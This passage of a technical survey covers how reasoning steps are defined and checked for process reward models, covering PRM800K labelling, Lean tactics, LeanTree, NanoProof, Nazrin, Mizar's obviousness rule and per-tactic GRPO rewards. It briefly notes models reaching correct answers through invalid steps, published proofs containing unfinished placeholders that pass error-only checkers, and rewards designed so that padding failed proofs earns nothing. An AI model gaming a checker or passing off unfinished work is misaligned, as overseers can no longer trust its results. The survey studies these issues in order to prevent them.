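# Defining reasoning steps by their logic: proof tactics, single deductions and equation steps in process supervision

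## What makes a step logical, and what a checker can say about it

Process supervision trains a language model, or chooses among its outputs, by judging each step of its reasoning and not only its final answer. Outcome supervision judges only the final answer. This takes little effort, because a program can compare the answer with the known one. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) observes that two prominent published recipes for training reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's and Kimi K1.5's, rely mainly on outcome supervision. Its weakness is that a model can make a mistake and still reach the correct answer. For *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), annotators with doctoral-level expertise in mathematics looked for the earliest error in solutions written by models. Among solutions with a correct final answer, 3.5% of those to problems from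 a grade-school set contained an error, as did 51.8% of those to problems from Omni-MATH, an olympiad-level set.

A process reward model (PRM) is a learned model that takes a problem and a solution up to some step and scores that step. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) writes the score of step t as r_t = σ(f(x, s₁, …, s_t)), where x is the problem, s₁ to s_t are the steps so far, f is the trained network and σ maps the network's output to a number between 0 and 1. Developers use these scores as rewards in reinforcement learning and to choose between answers. In best-of-N selection, a model writes N solutions to one problem, the PRM scores them, and the system keeps the highest-scoring one. To get a single score for each solution, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) multiplies the step scores together, so one very low step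 score gives the whole solution a low score.

A PRM learns from labelled steps, so its training data needs a rule for where each step starts and ends. Most datasets divide steps by the layout of the text. A smaller body of work defines a step by its logic, as a command in a formal prover, a deduction from named premises, or a change to an equation. At least in principle, a program can check such a step and use the result as its label.

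### Steps marked off by layout

A layout step is a unit marked off by the form of the text, such as a line break, a blank line or a label like "Step 3". The usual example is PRM800K, a dataset that Lightman and colleagues released, with 800,000 labels on the steps of model-written solutions to competition problems from the MATH dataset. The model wrote each solution as a series of lines, and each line counted as a step. Annotators labeled a line −1 if it was wrong, 0 if it was correct but made no progress, and +1 if it was correct and moved the solution forward.

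One problem in PRM800K asks for the greatest common factor of 20! and 200,000. The first line of the model's solution states the goal of finding the largest integer that divides both numbers, and the second is a plan to factor them into primes. The annotator labeled both lines 0. Neither contains an inference that could be valid or invalid. The third line, 200,000 = 2⁵ · 10⁴ = 2⁹ · 5⁴, contains two equations. The first is false, since 2⁵ · 10⁴ is 320,000, but the second is true. The annotator could give the line only one label for both equations, and chose −1.

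Later work has mostly kept the convention but splits at blank lines instead of single line breaks. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) and *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) both split solutions this way. According to *TRACES* (2026), paragraph breaks are the most widely adopted boundary, and the literature has no agreed definition of a reasoning step. The survey by Zheng and colleagues notes that a PRM may penalize sound reasoning only because the solution was split at an awkward place.

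*ProcessBench* ran into this problem with solutions collected from twelve models. Some models used blank lines so often that the steps were short and logically incomplete, while others used them so rarely that one paragraph held several pieces of argument. *ProcessBench* therefore deleted every line break and had a language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, insert new ones. This evened out the size of the steps but did not define a step, because the boundaries now depended on where that model split the text.

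Studies of the content of reasoning text find both defects, lines with no inference and lines with too many. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) maps the links between the parts of a model's reasoning and needs separate kinds of link for inferring, planning and restating. *Safe* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) sets aside a category of steps that need no verification, such as repetitions and summaries. *FaithSieve* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) notes that a single written step may substitute a value, expand a definition, introduce a new fact and switch to a different goal.

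### Context, claim and licence

A logical step consists of a context, a claim and a licence. The context is the assumptions in force and the results already reached. The claim is what the step adds. The licence is whatever justifies moving from the context to the claim, such as a rule of inference, a known theorem or an algebraic operation. By this definition, a sentence that announces a plan is not a step, and a line with two claims counts as two steps.

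Some recent formats for model reasoning come close to this triple. *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (Chen, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) has a model write each step as a short record listing the earlier statements it depends on, the conclusion in a formal language, and the rule applied. *DAG-Math* (Zhang, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2025) treats a solution as a graph whose nodes are conclusions and whose edges are justifications. In its worked example, the context is the equation 2 log(x − 1) = log k, the claim is (x − 1)² = k, and the licence is the fact that equal logarithms have equal arguments. The paper cautions that a model often leaves the justification unstated, so a reader has to reconstruct it. It also notes that the same passage can be divided into justification and conclusion in more than one way, although the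 graph as a whole becomes unique once each step is limited to one conclusion.

Even when a step's claim is true, a checker has reason to ask where it came from, as the experiments of Puduppully and colleagues show. They used iGSM, a benchmark of synthetic grade-school word problems whose generator records which quantity depends on which. In one problem, the number of organs in a manatee is the number of its salivary glands plus the number of its ilea. Each manatee has 21 salivary glands, and each salt marsh happens to have 21 manatees. A derivation that adds the marsh's manatees to the ilea therefore gets the correct total from the wrong quantity. Arithmetic checks accept this derivation, so catching the error requires a check on the inputs.

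Such cases were common. The team trained small language models only on valid derivations and then tested them on problems longer than any in training. On the hardest problems, 31.6% of the correct answers came with an invalid derivation, and more than half of those derivations had passed every test of syntax and arithmetic. The checker also looks only at which quantities a step combines and ignores the operation that combines them, so a derivation can pass all the tests and still end in a wrong answer.

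### A running example

One small theorem can illustrate all three units: for every real number x, if x² − 5x + 6 = 0, then x = 2 or x = 3. An ordinary proof goes as follows.

> Suppose x² − 5x + 6 = 0. The left side factors as (x − 2)(x − 3), so (x − 2)(x − 3) = 0. A product of two real numbers is zero only if at least one of them is zero, so x − 2 = 0 or x − 3 = 0. Hence x = 2 or x = 3.

A flawed version goes wrong at the factoring.

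> Suppose x² − 5x + 6 = 0. The left side factors as (x − 1)(x − 6), so (x − 1)(x − 6) = 0. A product of two real numbers is zero only if at least one of them is zero, so x − 1 = 0 or x − 6 = 0. Hence x = 1 or x = 6.

The mistake is natural because 1 and 6 multiply to 6. But they add up to 7, so the product expands to x² − 7x + 6. The two expressions are equal only at x = 0.

Each proof is one paragraph, so it counts as one step if steps are defined by layout. But it contains at least three logical inferences: factoring, applying the rule about zero products, and solving two small equations. The last inference splits into two cases with some arithmetic in each, which a scheme that allows only very elementary licences would count separately. So the triple determines what a step must contain, but the size of a step depends on which licences are permitted.

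### What each check tests

Lean is a programming language and proof assistant in which people write mathematical statements and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check them. Users typically build a proof with commands called tactics. Each tactic turns one proof state into another, where a proof state consists of the goals still to be proved and the assumptions available for each. A comparatively small program called the kernel checks the finished proof against the rules of Lean's logic. Users rely on the kernel for correctness because it should reject any faulty proof that results from a bug in a tactic.

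| Unit | Context | Claim | Licence | What the check tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tactic | The goal and its assumptions | The old goal reduces to the goals that remain | The tactic used | Proofs of the remaining goals would suffice for the old goal |
| Deduction | The named premises | The conclusion | A rule of inference | The premises entail the conclusion |
| Equation step | The old equation, with any conditions on its variables | The new equation | An algebraic operation | The new equation follows from the old one, or is equivalent to it |

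A tactic usually works backwards from a goal to what would be enough to prove it. Suppose a proof has established "x − 2 = 0 or x − 3 = 0" and the goal is "x = 2 or x = 3". A case split replaces this goal with two copies, one assuming x − 2 = 0 and the other assuming x − 3 = 0. The step is sound because proving both copies would prove the original goal, but it doesn't show that either copy is provable.

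A deduction works forwards from premises to a conclusion. It is valid if the premises entail the conclusion, meaning that the conclusion is true in every case where the premises are true. For example, the equation (x − 2)(x − 3) = 0 and the fact that a product is zero only when one of its factors is zero together entail that x − 2 = 0 or x − 3 = 0. The checker also examines the choice of premises, so if the writer left out the equation, the check would fail even though the conclusion is true in the proof.

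An equation step can be held to either of two standards. The weaker is that the new equation follows from the old one, meaning that every solution of the old equation also solves the new one. The stronger is equivalence, which requires the two equations to have exactly the same solutions. The logarithm example meets only the weaker standard. Every solution of 2 log(x − 1) = log k satisfies (x − 1)² = k, but for positive k the second equation has the extra solution x = 1 − √k, at which log(x − 1) is undefined over the reals. A proof of an "if … then" statement needs only the weaker standard, while finding all the solutions requires either equivalence or testing the candidates at the end. The flawed factoring meets neither standard, since x = 2 solves x² − 5x + 6 = 0 but makes (x − 1)(x − 6) equal to −4.

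That value of x is a counterexample, so it refutes the step. Failing to find a proof is much weaker evidence against a step, because the step may be correct and the search too weak. Many checkers therefore need a third verdict, "undecided", besides "valid" and "invalid". A checker's coverage is the share of steps, or of whole solutions, that it can decide.

Prose adds another source of error. Lean cannot process the proof above as written, so a model first has to translate it into a formal language, a task called autoformalization. The translation may not be faithful, meaning that the formal statement may differ in meaning from the original sentence. Wang and colleagues stress that Lean verifies only the statement it is given. Suppose a model translates the flawed factoring as "if x² − 7x + 6 = 0, then (x − 1)(x − 6) = 0". Lean will prove that, but the proof has no bearing on the mistake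 in the text. Researchers have built ways to score faithfulness, but these rely on a model's judgement too. Chen and colleagues note a related gap in their own format, where the formal records may not cover every claim in the prose even if they all pass.

### Validity and progress

A reasoning step can be valid without being useful, or the reverse. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025), a survey of how researchers grade reasoning, separates the two properties. A step is valid if it contains no error, which some authors define as entailment by the earlier steps and others as correct calculation. It has utility, which this report calls progress, if it contributes to reaching the correct answer.

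A valid step may make no progress. For example, x² − 5x + 7 = 1 follows from x² − 5x + 6 = 0 but is no closer to the solutions. In Lean, a valid step can even leave a goal that cannot be proved. If a user begins the proof of "x = 2 or x = 3" by choosing to prove the left half, Lean accepts the tactic because a proof of x = 2 would prove the disjunction. But x might be 3, so the remaining goal has no proof.

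Human labelling schemes often record both correctness and progress. In PRM800K, steps labelled 0 and +1 are all correct, and the label depends on how much progress the labeller judged the step to make. *VersaPRM* (2025) has a middle grade, "OK", for steps that are correct and verifiable but redundant, or that advance the solution only partly.

If a grade covers both validity and progress, a logical checker can supply only the validity half. It can judge validity from the step's context, claim and justification, all of which exist once the step is complete. Progress depends on whether some continuation reaches the goal and whether this particular solver is likely to find it. A strong solver may finish easily from the same logical position where a weak one is stuck. A prover can establish that a proof is finished, but no other fact about progress. Until then, the number of open goals is a poor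 guide to the distance left, since a useful case split raises it.

Researchers commonly estimate progress by sampling. According to *LeanPRM* (2026), step labels mostly come from human annotators or from the outcomes of sampled continuations. In the second method, a model continues the solution several times from a given step, and the label depends on how many continuations reach the known answer. Zhang and colleagues, of Alibaba's Qwen team, sampled eight continuations from each step and, in one version, counted the step as correct if any of them succeeded. They argue that such labels suit a value model, which predicts future success, whereas a PRM should judge the current step. The labels can misjudge a step because a capable model may reach the answer despite an error in that step, and a weak model may go wrong after a correct one.

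Their comparison of training data supports the distinction. On *ProcessBench*, where the task is to locate the first error or report that there is none, a PRM trained on 860,000 examples with sampled labels scored 40.1. The score was 46.5 when a language model acting as judge labelled the same examples, and 56.5 with 264,000 human-labelled examples from PRM800K. The order was reversed in best-of-8 selection, where average accuracy was 65.9% with sampled labels, 65.3% with the judge's labels and 64.9% with human labels. Those gaps are too small to support a firm conclusion, and a majority vote among the eight answers beat all three PRMs at 66.2%. The gaps in error location are large, so a model can learn something about which solutions will succeed and still be bad at finding the mistake in one.

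Liu and colleagues accept the division and use both kinds of evidence. They call checking a completed step retrospective and estimating later success prospective. They combine a score based on Lean's verdicts with an ordinary PRM's score.

### After the first error

Most datasets use the first-error rule, which counts the first wrong step and every later step as wrong, even if a later step follows correctly from the mistake. *AutoPRM* (2024) describes how annotators find the first significant error, then mark the steps before it "correct" and the later ones "incorrect". Jia and colleagues state the rule formally by attaching the label to the whole solution up to a given point. Let y_t be 1 if the first t steps contain an error and 0 otherwise. Then y_{t+1} ≥ y_t, since adding a step cannot remove an earlier error.

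In the second phase of PRM800K, annotators stopped at the first error, so later steps have no label. The Qwen team likewise discarded every step after one labelled incorrect. *ProcessBench* explains the reasoning behind these choices. If a solution computes x = 2 where it should have x = 3, the following lines may obey the rules of algebra and still belong to a wrong solution, so their individual correctness is debatable. The rule that every step after the first error is wrong fits less well when a model notices its mistake and repairs it. Applied strictly, the rule marks the repair as wrong too, whereas the *VersaPRM* guidelines allow a step that corrects an earlier mistake to earn the top grade.

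In the flawed proof, a checker that judges each deduction from its own premises rejects the factoring but accepts the other two inferences. If (x − 1)(x − 6) = 0, then x − 1 = 0 or x − 6 = 0, and so x = 1 or x = 6. The first-error rule marks all three steps wrong. Both sets of labels are accurate, because the checker's labels show whether each conclusion follows from its premises, while the first-error labels show whether the argument is correct up to that point.

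The verdict also depends on how much context the checker receives. After the bad factoring, the full context contains both x² − 5x + 6 = 0 and (x − 1)(x − 6) = 0. No number satisfies both equations, because subtracting one from the other gives x = 0, which solves neither. Contradictory premises entail every statement, so a checker working from the full context would be right to accept "hence x = 40" next. A checker that sees only the named premise (x − 1)(x − 6) = 0 would reject it, because x could be 1.

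## Dividing a formal proof into tactic steps

Tactics are a natural way to divide a Lean proof into steps. The user writes them one after another, and Lean can report whether each one worked and which goals remain. But a single tactic may make one small inference or finish a whole theorem, and some tactics contain other tactics, so anyone who wants to label tactics has to decide which ones to count as steps.

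### How Lean processes a tactic

Lean first parses the text of a proof into a syntax tree, in which every tactic is a node. It then elaborates each tactic, working out what the user left unstated. For example, by the theorem `mul_eq_zero` in Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library, a · b = 0 exactly when a = 0 or b = 0. If a user applies this theorem to (x − 2)(x − 3) = 0 for real x, Lean infers that a is x − 2 and b is x − 3. Lean must also check that the theorem applies to the real numbers, since it fails in some other systems, such as arithmetic modulo 6, where 2 · 3 = 0.

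Running the tactic then builds part of a proof term, the expression that Lean stores as the actual proof. *LeanTree*, a 2025 paper by Kripner, Šustr and Straka, describes the unfilled parts of the term as holes, which Lean calls metavariables. The proof term starts as one hole. A tactic fills one or more holes, often with expressions that contain new holes, and the holes that remain are the open goals. A case split, for example, fills a hole with an expression that has one new hole for each case. When no holes remain, the kernel checks the finished term. *Proof Artifact Co-training for Theorem Proving with Language Models*, a 2021 paper on training models with proof terms, calls tactics metaprograms, programs that construct Lean expressions.

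### The running example in Lean

The theorem about x² − 5x + 6 = 0 can be proved in Lean as follows.

```lean
example (x : ℝ) (h : x ^ 2 - 5 * x + 6 = 0) : x = 2 ∨ x = 3 := by
  have h1 : (x - 2) * (x - 3) = 0 := by linarith
  have h2 : x - 2 = 0 ∨ x - 3 = 0 := mul_eq_zero.mp h1
  rcases h2 with h3 | h3
  · left
    linarith
  · right
    linarith
```

The first line states the theorem and names its assumption `h`. `by` opens a block of tactics. `have` states an intermediate result, `rcases` splits the proof into cases, and `left` and `right` choose which half of an "or" to prove. `linarith`, a tactic for linear arithmetic, multiplies out products and then treats x and x² as unrelated unknowns, which is enough to confirm the factoring. The proof state changes as follows.

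| Tactic | Change in the assumptions | Goals open afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | x is real; `h`: x² − 5x + 6 = 0 | x = 2 ∨ x = 3 |
| `have h1` | none yet | (x − 2)(x − 3) = 0, then x = 2 ∨ x = 3 |
| `linarith` | adds `h1`: (x − 2)(x − 3) = 0 | x = 2 ∨ x = 3 |
| `have h2` | adds `h2`: x − 2 = 0 ∨ x − 3 = 0 | x = 2 ∨ x = 3 |
| `rcases` | replaces `h2` with `h3`: x − 2 = 0 in one case, x − 3 = 0 in the other | x = 2 ∨ x = 3, once for each case |
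| `left` | none | x = 2, then x = 2 ∨ x = 3 for the second case |
| `linarith` | none | x = 2 ∨ x = 3 for the second case |
| `right` | none | x = 3 |
| `linarith` | none | none |

The flawed proof concludes that x = 1 or x = 6, so its Lean version has that statement as its goal, and its first tactic is `have h1 : (x - 1) * (x - 6) = 0 := by linarith`. Lean marks this `linarith` with an error that begins:

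```
linarith failed to find a contradiction
```

The wording reflects how `linarith` works. To prove that two quantities are equal, it assumes that one is smaller than the other and looks for a contradiction. Here it assumes that (x − 1)(x − 6) < 0. But x = 2 satisfies both this assumption and `h`, so there is no contradiction.

The message alone doesn't show that the claim is false, because `linarith` gives the same message for true claims it can't prove. For example, `h` implies x > 0, since 5x = x² + 6. `linarith` fails to prove this because it doesn't use the fact that x² ≥ 0. The related tactic `nlinarith` adds that fact to its assumptions and succeeds.

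After the error, Lean continues as if `h1` had been proved and reports no errors in the later tactics, but it still rejects the theorem. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) counts every tactic absent from the error log as a verified step, even if the whole proof fails. By that rule, only the factoring in the flawed proof counts as wrong.

### Checking a proof before it is finished

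Process supervision must judge each tactic without waiting for the kernel to check the finished proof. *HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving* (2022) describes a prover that searches for proofs one tactic at a time. The prover runs the kernel after every tactic because tactics sometimes generate incorrect proofs.

Kripner and colleagues saw the effect of leaving this check out. Their prover used Lean REPL, a program that lets other software run Lean interactively. Lean REPL updates the proof state after a valid tactic and otherwise returns an error that identifies the faulty tactic (Jana, Kale and colleagues, 2025, *PROOFBRIDGE*). At first, it did not run the kernel on what each tactic had inserted. As a result, it accepted 12 incorrect proofs that the prover found for problems from MiniF2F, a benchmark of 488 formalized olympiad and undergraduate problems. One of these proofs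 contained a placeholder whose value Lean could not determine, and Lean rejected that proof when processing it in the ordinary way.

The developers of Lean REPL then changed it to check the whole proof term after each tactic, but this made the kernel reject some correct steps. A prover can work on two branches of a proof separately, and progress in one branch does not fill the hole left by the other, so the full term stays incomplete. Kripner and colleagues check only the expressions that the latest tactic inserted. If each expression fits its hole, the whole term is correct once every hole is filled. The total amount of checking also grows linearly with the length of the proof, rather than quadratically as it does when the full term is rechecked after each tactic.

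An unfinished proof can also pass without an error. Lean has a placeholder, `sorry`, that closes a goal without proving it and produces only a warning. The tactic `apply?`, which searches the library for a useful lemma, has the same effect if a user leaves it in a final proof. Kripner and colleagues found `apply?` in two proofs of Putnam competition problems published with the prover DeepSeek-Prover-V2. A checker that rejects only errors would accept both proofs.

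### What counts as one tactic

The correct proof above has seven lines of tactics. Its main block contains five items, because each bullet counts as one item with its own tactics inside. A count of all the named tactics, including the `linarith` nested in the first line, gives eight. A user could also merge the first three lines into one:

```lean
  rcases mul_eq_zero.mp (show (x - 2) * (x - 3) = 0 by linarith) with h3 | h3
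```

This makes the same inferences, but a labeller who labels each line now gives a single label to the factoring, the zero-product rule and the case split. If the factoring were wrong, the label would not show which of the three had failed.

Other parts of Lean's syntax cause similar problems. The `cases` tactic can include the full proof of every case, and in one of Kripner and colleagues' examples it is ten lines long. Users routinely put several rewrites, each replacing one side of a known equation with the other, into one `rw` command. Some commands combine tactics, such as `<;>`, which runs the tactic on its right on every goal produced by the one on its left. The number of inferences then depends on how many goals appear when the proof runs.

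Researchers divide Lean proofs into tactic steps in different ways. *Lean Census* (2026), a study of AI-generated Lean code, counts the tactic steps in the elaborated proof, including those nested inside others. According to Kripner and colleagues, LeanDojo, a widely used dataset of Lean proofs, keeps tactics as they appear in the source file, so a `cases` tactic that spans ten lines is a single entry.

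Automation is harder to split into steps, because the source file doesn't show them. In *Anatomy of a Formal Proof*, Avigad, Commelin and colleagues (2024) work through a proof that two eigenvectors with different eigenvalues are linearly independent. An eigenvector of a linear map f is a nonzero vector that f only rescales, so the two eigenvectors x and y satisfy f(x) = μx and f(y) = νy, where μ and ν are their eigenvalues. One line of the proof needs f(ax + by) = aμx + bνy, which a single call, `simp [hx, hy]`, proves. `simp` simplifies a goal by rewriting it with a large store of library equations and any others the user names, in this case the eigenvector equations `hx` and `hy`.

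Written out by hand, the same argument takes three lines:

1. f(ax + by) = f(ax) + f(by), by the library lemma `map_add`.
2. f(ax) + f(by) = a f(x) + b f(y), by the lemma `map_smul`, used twice.
3. a f(x) + b f(y) = aμx + bνy, by `hx` and `hy`.

So the one call stands for three lines and five rewrites. Avigad and colleagues present this as a benefit, because formal proofs often require people to spell out inferences they find obvious. The drawback for process supervision is that if the call fails, the labeller can't tell which of the five rewrites was missing.

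The gap is much larger for `nlinarith`, which multiplies pairs of known inequalities together, adds facts such as x² ≥ 0, and searches for a combination that proves the goal. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) note that one call may correspond to many thousands of primitive logical steps, and ask, "Is this one step or thousands?" They answer that it depends on the level of abstraction, and compare it to counting a call to a sorting function as one line of a program. They therefore decline to give a maximum reasoning depth for MiniF2F in their comparison of benchmarks.

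Arkoudas and Batzoglou consider getting a definite count of steps by expanding every proof into a fixed low-level system and measuring the result. Researchers in proof complexity, the study of how long proofs must be in different formal systems, already do this. But a reader would learn little about the reasoning from the count. An argument that a mathematician sees as two steps may expand into thousands, most of them trivial, while a hard problem may have a short brute-force proof. The expanded proof is also hard to read. Arkoudas and Batzoglou liken Lean's proof terms to compiled machine code and observe that even experienced users seldom look at them.

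The choice of unit also affects what a model learns. *Reap* (2026) trained a small model to search for Lean proofs and counted tactics to measure how much work a proof takes. Later in training, the model increasingly packed several operations into a single tactic. This can shorten the search, but it can also lower the tactic count without reducing the computation.

### LeanTree and NanoProof: one goal at a time

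LeanTree is a tool and dataset for breaking human-written Lean proofs into smaller steps. It first matches each tactic to the goal it acts on, which turns the list of tactics into a tree with one goal at each node. It then simplifies the tactics by taking out nested blocks and giving each its own goal, moving the proof of each case out of the `cases` command, and splitting a merged `rw` into single rewrites. In the running example, the nested `linarith` would become a separate step with its own goal, and the two cases would become separate branches.

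Some goals have to stay together because they share an unknown value. Suppose a user proves 2 ≤ 5 by transitivity, without choosing the number in between. Lean then has two goals, 2 ≤ ?m and ?m ≤ 5, where ?m stands for the missing number. If one branch sets ?m to 7, the first goal is easy to prove and the second is impossible. LeanTree keeps such goals in one node until a tactic chooses the number. Finally, it runs each whole tree in Lean and discards any that fail.

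The main drawback is that some proofs cannot be converted. The 2025 version produced 74,706 trees from Mathlib but failed on 23.0% of the library's tactic proofs, partly because of `calc`, Lean's format for chains of equations. *NanoProof* (Kripner and Straka, 2026) reports 92,927 trees and a failure rate of 9.53% for a later version that also splits `calc` blocks. The missing proofs are unlikely to be a random sample, since they tend to have unusual structure. Each call to an automated tactic such as `simp` or `linarith` still counts as one step.

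Kripner and colleagues tested whether Llemma-7B, a language model for mathematics, solves more MiniF2F test problems when it works one tactic at a time. The model solved 9.59% of the problems when it wrote whole proofs at once, 5.32% when it wrote one tactic at a time without seeing the proof state, and 18.36% when it wrote one tactic at a time and saw the proof state. In this experiment, cutting the proof into tactics lowered the success rate by itself, and the gain came from showing the model what each tactic had done. The experiment did not compare split proof states with unsplit ones, so it does not show how much splitting the states contributed.

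NanoProof is a prover with a billion parameters that was trained on these trees. Each training example consists of a proof state, the tactic a human used there, and the depth of the remaining proof. After further training on its own successful proofs, it solved 50.8% of the MiniF2F test problems with 16 attempts at each. It beat the two earlier provers closest to it in design, one of them HyperTree Proof Search, using about one-ninetieth of the computing power of one and one-seventh of the other. Kripner and Straka cite much higher scores for other provers: 95.1% for the best version of BFS-Prover-V2, which works tactic by tactic on unsplit states with the help of a separate planning model, and 99.6% for Seed-Prover, which is built on a large language model. These systems start from much larger pretrained models, so we can't tell from this comparison whether splitting helps, but it does show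 that a prover can reach a very high score without it.

NanoProof also indicates how often valid tactics achieve nothing. The system discards a tactic if it leads back to a goal that appeared earlier on the same path. In one run, this removed 18% of the tactics that Lean had accepted. After finding a proof, the system tries deleting tactics one by one and keeps each deletion that leaves the proof valid. This shortened 59% of the proofs that had more than one tactic. In the example Kripner and Straka give, the prover used 30 tactics to show that x² + 49 = (x + 7i)(x − 7i) for complex x, although three were enough. A checker that labels each tactic by whether Lean accepts it would label all 30 positive.

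### Nazrin: a fixed set of small tactics

*Nazrin* (Aniva, Oikawa and colleagues, 2026) replaces the tactics themselves. It defines a set of tactics as atomic if it allows only finitely many moves at any point in a proof, counting every choice of arguments, and is complete, meaning that it can prove every theorem provable in Lean.

Many ordinary tactics break the finiteness condition. `simp` takes any number of lemmas, and `use`, which supplies an example to prove that something exists, takes an expression of any length. The `have` in the running example breaks it too, because the user can state any formula there, and no finite list contains every formula a user might need. The formula stated in this example, (x − 2)(x − 3) = 0, is the main idea of the proof.

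Lean builds every term from a short list of constructions, such as functions, constants and the application of a function to an argument. Nazrin's tactics are complete because there is at least one for each construction that can appear at the top of a proof term. The conversion program can therefore use a finished proof to choose tactics. If the goal is "for every x, Y" and the proof is a function that takes x to a proof of Y, the program chooses `intro`, which introduces x and leaves the goal Y. It repeats this for each remaining goal, and postpones any goal for which it has no suitable tactic yet.

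Nazrin initially leaves intermediate claims blank. Its tactic `tailArg` replaces a goal Y with the tasks of finding a statement ?X, proving ?X, and proving that ?X implies Y. This keeps the number of moves finite, but it creates several goals that depend on the same undecided statement. Aniva and colleagues try to minimize such goals because a prover has to choose which to work on first, and a bad choice can make the others impossible.

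The researchers applied the conversion to 170,180 theorems from Lean's standard library and Mathlib, with a limit of 3,000 steps for each. It succeeded for about 58%. The tactics are complete in principle, but the program did not find a usable sequence for the rest, either because it reached the limit or because its rules for ordering the goals failed. A small neural network trained on the converted proofs then proved 57% of a random sample of later theorems in the standard library and 34% of a later part of Mathlib, within 15 seconds per theorem. The researchers gave it the relevant lemmas in advance, which makes the task easier. The network proved some theorems that two of Lean's built-in automation tactics, `aesop` and `grind`, could not. These figures are not comparable with NanoProof's score on competition problems.

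Aniva and colleagues suggest measuring difficulty by the length of the converted proof, since passing long arguments to a few tactics no longer makes a proof look short. This is better than counting ordinary tactics, but atomic tactics still differ in how much they do. Nazrin's set includes `decide`, which computes whether a statement is true and can check a claim for every number below 20 in a single call. The finiteness condition allows this because it limits only the number of choices a prover has, not the amount of inference behind each one.

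### Which inferences are obvious enough

An older approach limits which inferences the checker accepts. In Mizar, a proof assistant that dates from the 1970s, users write a claim, the word `by`, and the premises that support it. TPTP's *Mizar Proof Structure* describes a deliberately limited checker, meant to accept only inferences a human would find obvious. Users have to break more complicated inferences into simpler ones.

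This requires a definition of "obvious". *Escape to Mizar for ATPs* (2012) traces the idea to work by Martin Davis and Piotr Rudnicki in the 1980s. It gives a rough version of Mizar's rule, in which an inference is obvious if it has a proof that uses at most one instance of each premise. An instance is the premise with particular values put in for its variables.

The zero-product step in the running example passes this test because it needs the premise that a product is zero only if one of its factors is zero just once, with x − 2 and x − 3 as the factors. Inferring from x(x − 2)(x − 3) = 0 that x = 0, x − 2 = 0 or x − 3 = 0 needs the premise twice, once to separate x − 3 from the rest and once to separate x from x − 2. This inference is not obvious under the rule, so the user has to write it as two steps. The definition sets a principled limit on the size of a step, which Lean's tactics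 lack.

Mizar also separates this kind of inference from the organization of a proof. *Reimplementing Mizar in Rust* (2023) describes special commands for organizing a proof. For example, if the goal is "A and B", the command `thus A` sends A to the checker and leaves B as the new goal. A labeller could use the same division to separate steps that make an inference from steps that only arrange the argument.

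A different definition of "obvious" gives a different set of steps. *Computer aided reasoning* compares two Mizar proofs of the same proposition that rest on the same idea but use different checkers, the stronger of which incorporates Davis's definition. *Improving legibility of natural deduction proofs is not trivial* (2014) reports that inferences that are obvious to people who write proofs are often not obvious to Mizar's checker, and vice versa. Mizar's rule also doesn't match other formal systems. Resolution, a basic rule in many automated provers, combines two statements by cancelling a part that one asserts and the other denies. *Escape to Mizar for ATPs* gives an example of a single resolution step that Mizar rejects as not obvious, so a translator has to replace it with a short proof.

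## Turning the prover's verdicts into training rewards

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts, making choices that led to a high reward more likely and others less likely. In theorem proving, the reward is typically a single yes-or-no signal on the completed proof, according to *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026). A proof that fails at its last tactic therefore gets the same reward as one that fails at its first. But Lean reports where an error occurred, so a trainer could give each tactic its own reward.

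*Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, by Minsu Kim and Se-Young Yun, tests this idea. They trained two 7-billion-parameter provers, STP-Lean and a version of DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, on 10,000 examples from a collection of 3.26 million proofs. The models write whole proofs in Lean, without prose explanations. Lean checks each proof, and a program converts Lean's report into numbers.

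### The reward for each tactic

The program lists the tactics of a proof in the order in which they start in the text. The proof as a whole gets an outcome reward of 1 if Lean accepts it and 0 if not. Each tactic also gets a reward of its own:

- 1 if Lean accepts the whole proof
- −0.05 if the proof fails and the tactic comes before the first error
- −0.1 if the proof fails and the tactic contains the first error or comes after it

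The last line is the first-error rule. Kim and Yun justify it by arguing that a language model writes from left to right, so everything after the error builds on an invalid beginning. Valid tactics in a failed proof never earn a positive reward, so a model can't increase its reward by adding harmless tactics to a proof that will fail.

Lean has 15 seconds to check each proof. If it runs out of time, all the rewards are zero, so a proof that times out gets slightly better tactic rewards than one that fails. When Kim and Yun tried other limits, 5 seconds gave the worst results because Lean often ran out of time even on fairly simple proofs.

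### How GRPO uses the rewards

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning method that compares several answers to the same problem. In this experiment, the model writes four proofs of each theorem. Each proof then gets an advantage, which measures how much better it did than the group:

outcome advantage = (outcome reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Ordinary GRPO gives every token (a word or piece of a word) in a proof the same advantage. For each token, it divides the probability under the updated model by the probability when the model wrote the proof, then multiplies this ratio by the advantage. Training adjusts the model to raise the average of these products, which makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. To keep the changes small, the objective gives no further credit for raising the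 ratio above 1.28 or lowering it below 0.8, and a penalty limits how far the model drifts from its starting point.

An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), gives different tokens different advantages by training a second network to predict the reward still to come. GRPO does without that network, but it can't tell the tactic that failed from the tactics around it. Kim and Yun therefore add a second term:

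tactic advantage = tactic reward − group mean of the outcome rewards

The group mean is the share of the four proofs that succeeded, so a failure on an easy theorem receives a larger penalty than one on a hard theorem. The tactic advantage applies only to the first token of each tactic. This is usually a keyword such as `have` or `apply`, and Kim and Yun reason that it determines the strategy of what follows.

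### One failed proof in numbers

Suppose the model makes four attempts at the running example and one succeeds. One of the failed attempts has five tactics:

```lean
example (x : ℝ) (h : x ^ 2 - 5 * x + 6 = 0) : x = 2 ∨ x = 3 := by
  left
  have h1 : x - 2 = 0 := by
    linarith
  apply sub_eq_zero.mp
  exact h1
```

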